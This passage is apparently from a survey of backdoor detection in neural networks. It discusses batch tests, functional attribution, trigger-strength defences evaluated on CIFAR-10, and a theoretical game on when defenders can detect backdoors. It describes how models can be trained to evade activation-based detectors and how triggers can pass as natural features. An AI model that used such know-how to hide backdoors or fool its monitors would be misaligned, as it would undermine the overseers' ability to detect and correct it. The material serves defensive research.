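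A batch test gives the same kind of protection as the filter, because it limits the product of ε and δ, not the harm from each prompt. One harmful prompt in a batch of 10,000 would have to lie 500 standard deviations out to trigger the test. An attacker who perfects a prompt on a private copy of an open model may need to send it only once. Batch tests therefore help against sustained misuse but do little against a single successful request.

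Functional attribution, which compares how losses respond to small changes in the model's parameters, also makes hiding harder. A model can often rearrange its activations without changing its answers, because later layers can compensate. The losses depend more directly on the answers, so disguising how they respond may interfere more with the attack. This may be why the method still worked on the model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

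That model was trained to evade a different kind of detector, so the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against a model trained to evade it. Keenan and colleagues also call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. That evidence covers unusual and adversarial images, and their tests on language models used planted behaviours, not jailbreaks.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

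Robust statistics can identify abnormal points only by assuming something about normal ones, such as a Gaussian distribution or a limit on the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane show that without any such assumption, estimating a mean under contamination can be impossible. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that without a comparable description of natural images, which nobody has, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature.

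In one example, the trigger is a hat. Some training pictures of cats include hats, all with the correct label, and the trained model tends to classify other pictures with hats as cats. A detector that flagged these training pictures would also have to flag pictures with other rare features that legitimately help predict a label. Some triggers work without being planted in the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet data label the whole picture "tennis ball".

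Every defence must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack, and each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Planted and clean examples separate in the activations, as spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume | Poisoning designed to avoid separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular structure | A natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Planted examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Planted examples with correct labels |
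| Every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can plant | Rare but useful features |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature, measured as the margin for the correct label, when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

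s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A model trained without planted examples should do badly on the trigger, and a model trained with all of them must do well for the backdoor to be effective. So g must rise steeply somewhere between zero and the number of planted examples. The trigger is also assumed to be the strongest feature of its size, because the attacker could have used a stronger one instead. This assumption restores some of the trade-off in mean estimation, since an attacker who weakens the trigger to hide it also weakens the attack.

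They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with poisoned pictures making up 1.5% to 10% of the training set. Retrained networks correctly labelled 83% to 85% of marked pictures after their defence, 13% to 86% after spectral signatures, and 20% to 81% after SPECTRE, which they tested in six settings. Spectral methods can therefore fail even against ordinary attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

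The new assumption can fail as well. In one setting with 5% of the data planted, the networks had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another planted example made no difference. The trigger's estimated strength was therefore close to zero, and the estimate separated planted from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on smaller subsets raised this to 0.993, but a defender would have to know to make that adjustment. The method also required training 100,000 networks per setting, which would be infeasible for a large language model. It can't detect harmful prompts to a finished model, because those prompts have no effect on training.

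### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when detection is possible even against an attacker who knows the defence. They study a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
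3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share q of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must tell which.

The defender can inspect the whole function. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored cases look identical. For example, the original function could behave oddly on the trigger, and the "backdoored" version could remove that oddity.

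If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. The highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · q))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if q is far below 1/VC.

The winning defence learns a replacement function from a random sample of the suspect function's answers. If the backdoor changes few answers, a small sample will probably contain none of them, so the replacement should behave like the original function. The defender trains many replacements this way, takes their majority vote on the input in question, and flags the input if the suspect function's answer differs from the vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender wins with probability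 at least 98.5% using samples of about 200,000 answers.

This result is of little direct use for language models. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so with billions of parameters the theorem would cover only extremely rare backdoors. The general version of the defence also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic computing power can detect harmful inputs for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble such a circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even after inspecting all of it. The proof therefore rules out a single efficient method that works on every model capable of such computations.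 Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though the researchers think it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense. Access to the training process might also give a defender enough information to succeed.

In some classes of model, a backdoor leaves a trace that an efficient defender can detect. A decision tree, for example, checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, each tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁴⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ can do so, which means the depths of the two leaves add up to more than 40 and at least one leaf is deeper than 20. A random input reaches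 a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, and the defender can find it by measuring once the depth of the leaf that the trigger reaches.

Like activation monitoring, this defence examines how the function reached its answer. But Christiano and colleagues also give an example where a similar approach fails, a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checked each gate for rare combinations would find nothing unusual, even on the one input where the two formulas differ. Activations can likewise look ordinary when each component is checked separately, even if the computation as a whole is rare.

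The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Someone writing a jailbreak can study the finished model before choosing the prompt, which the rules of the game don't allow the attacker to do.
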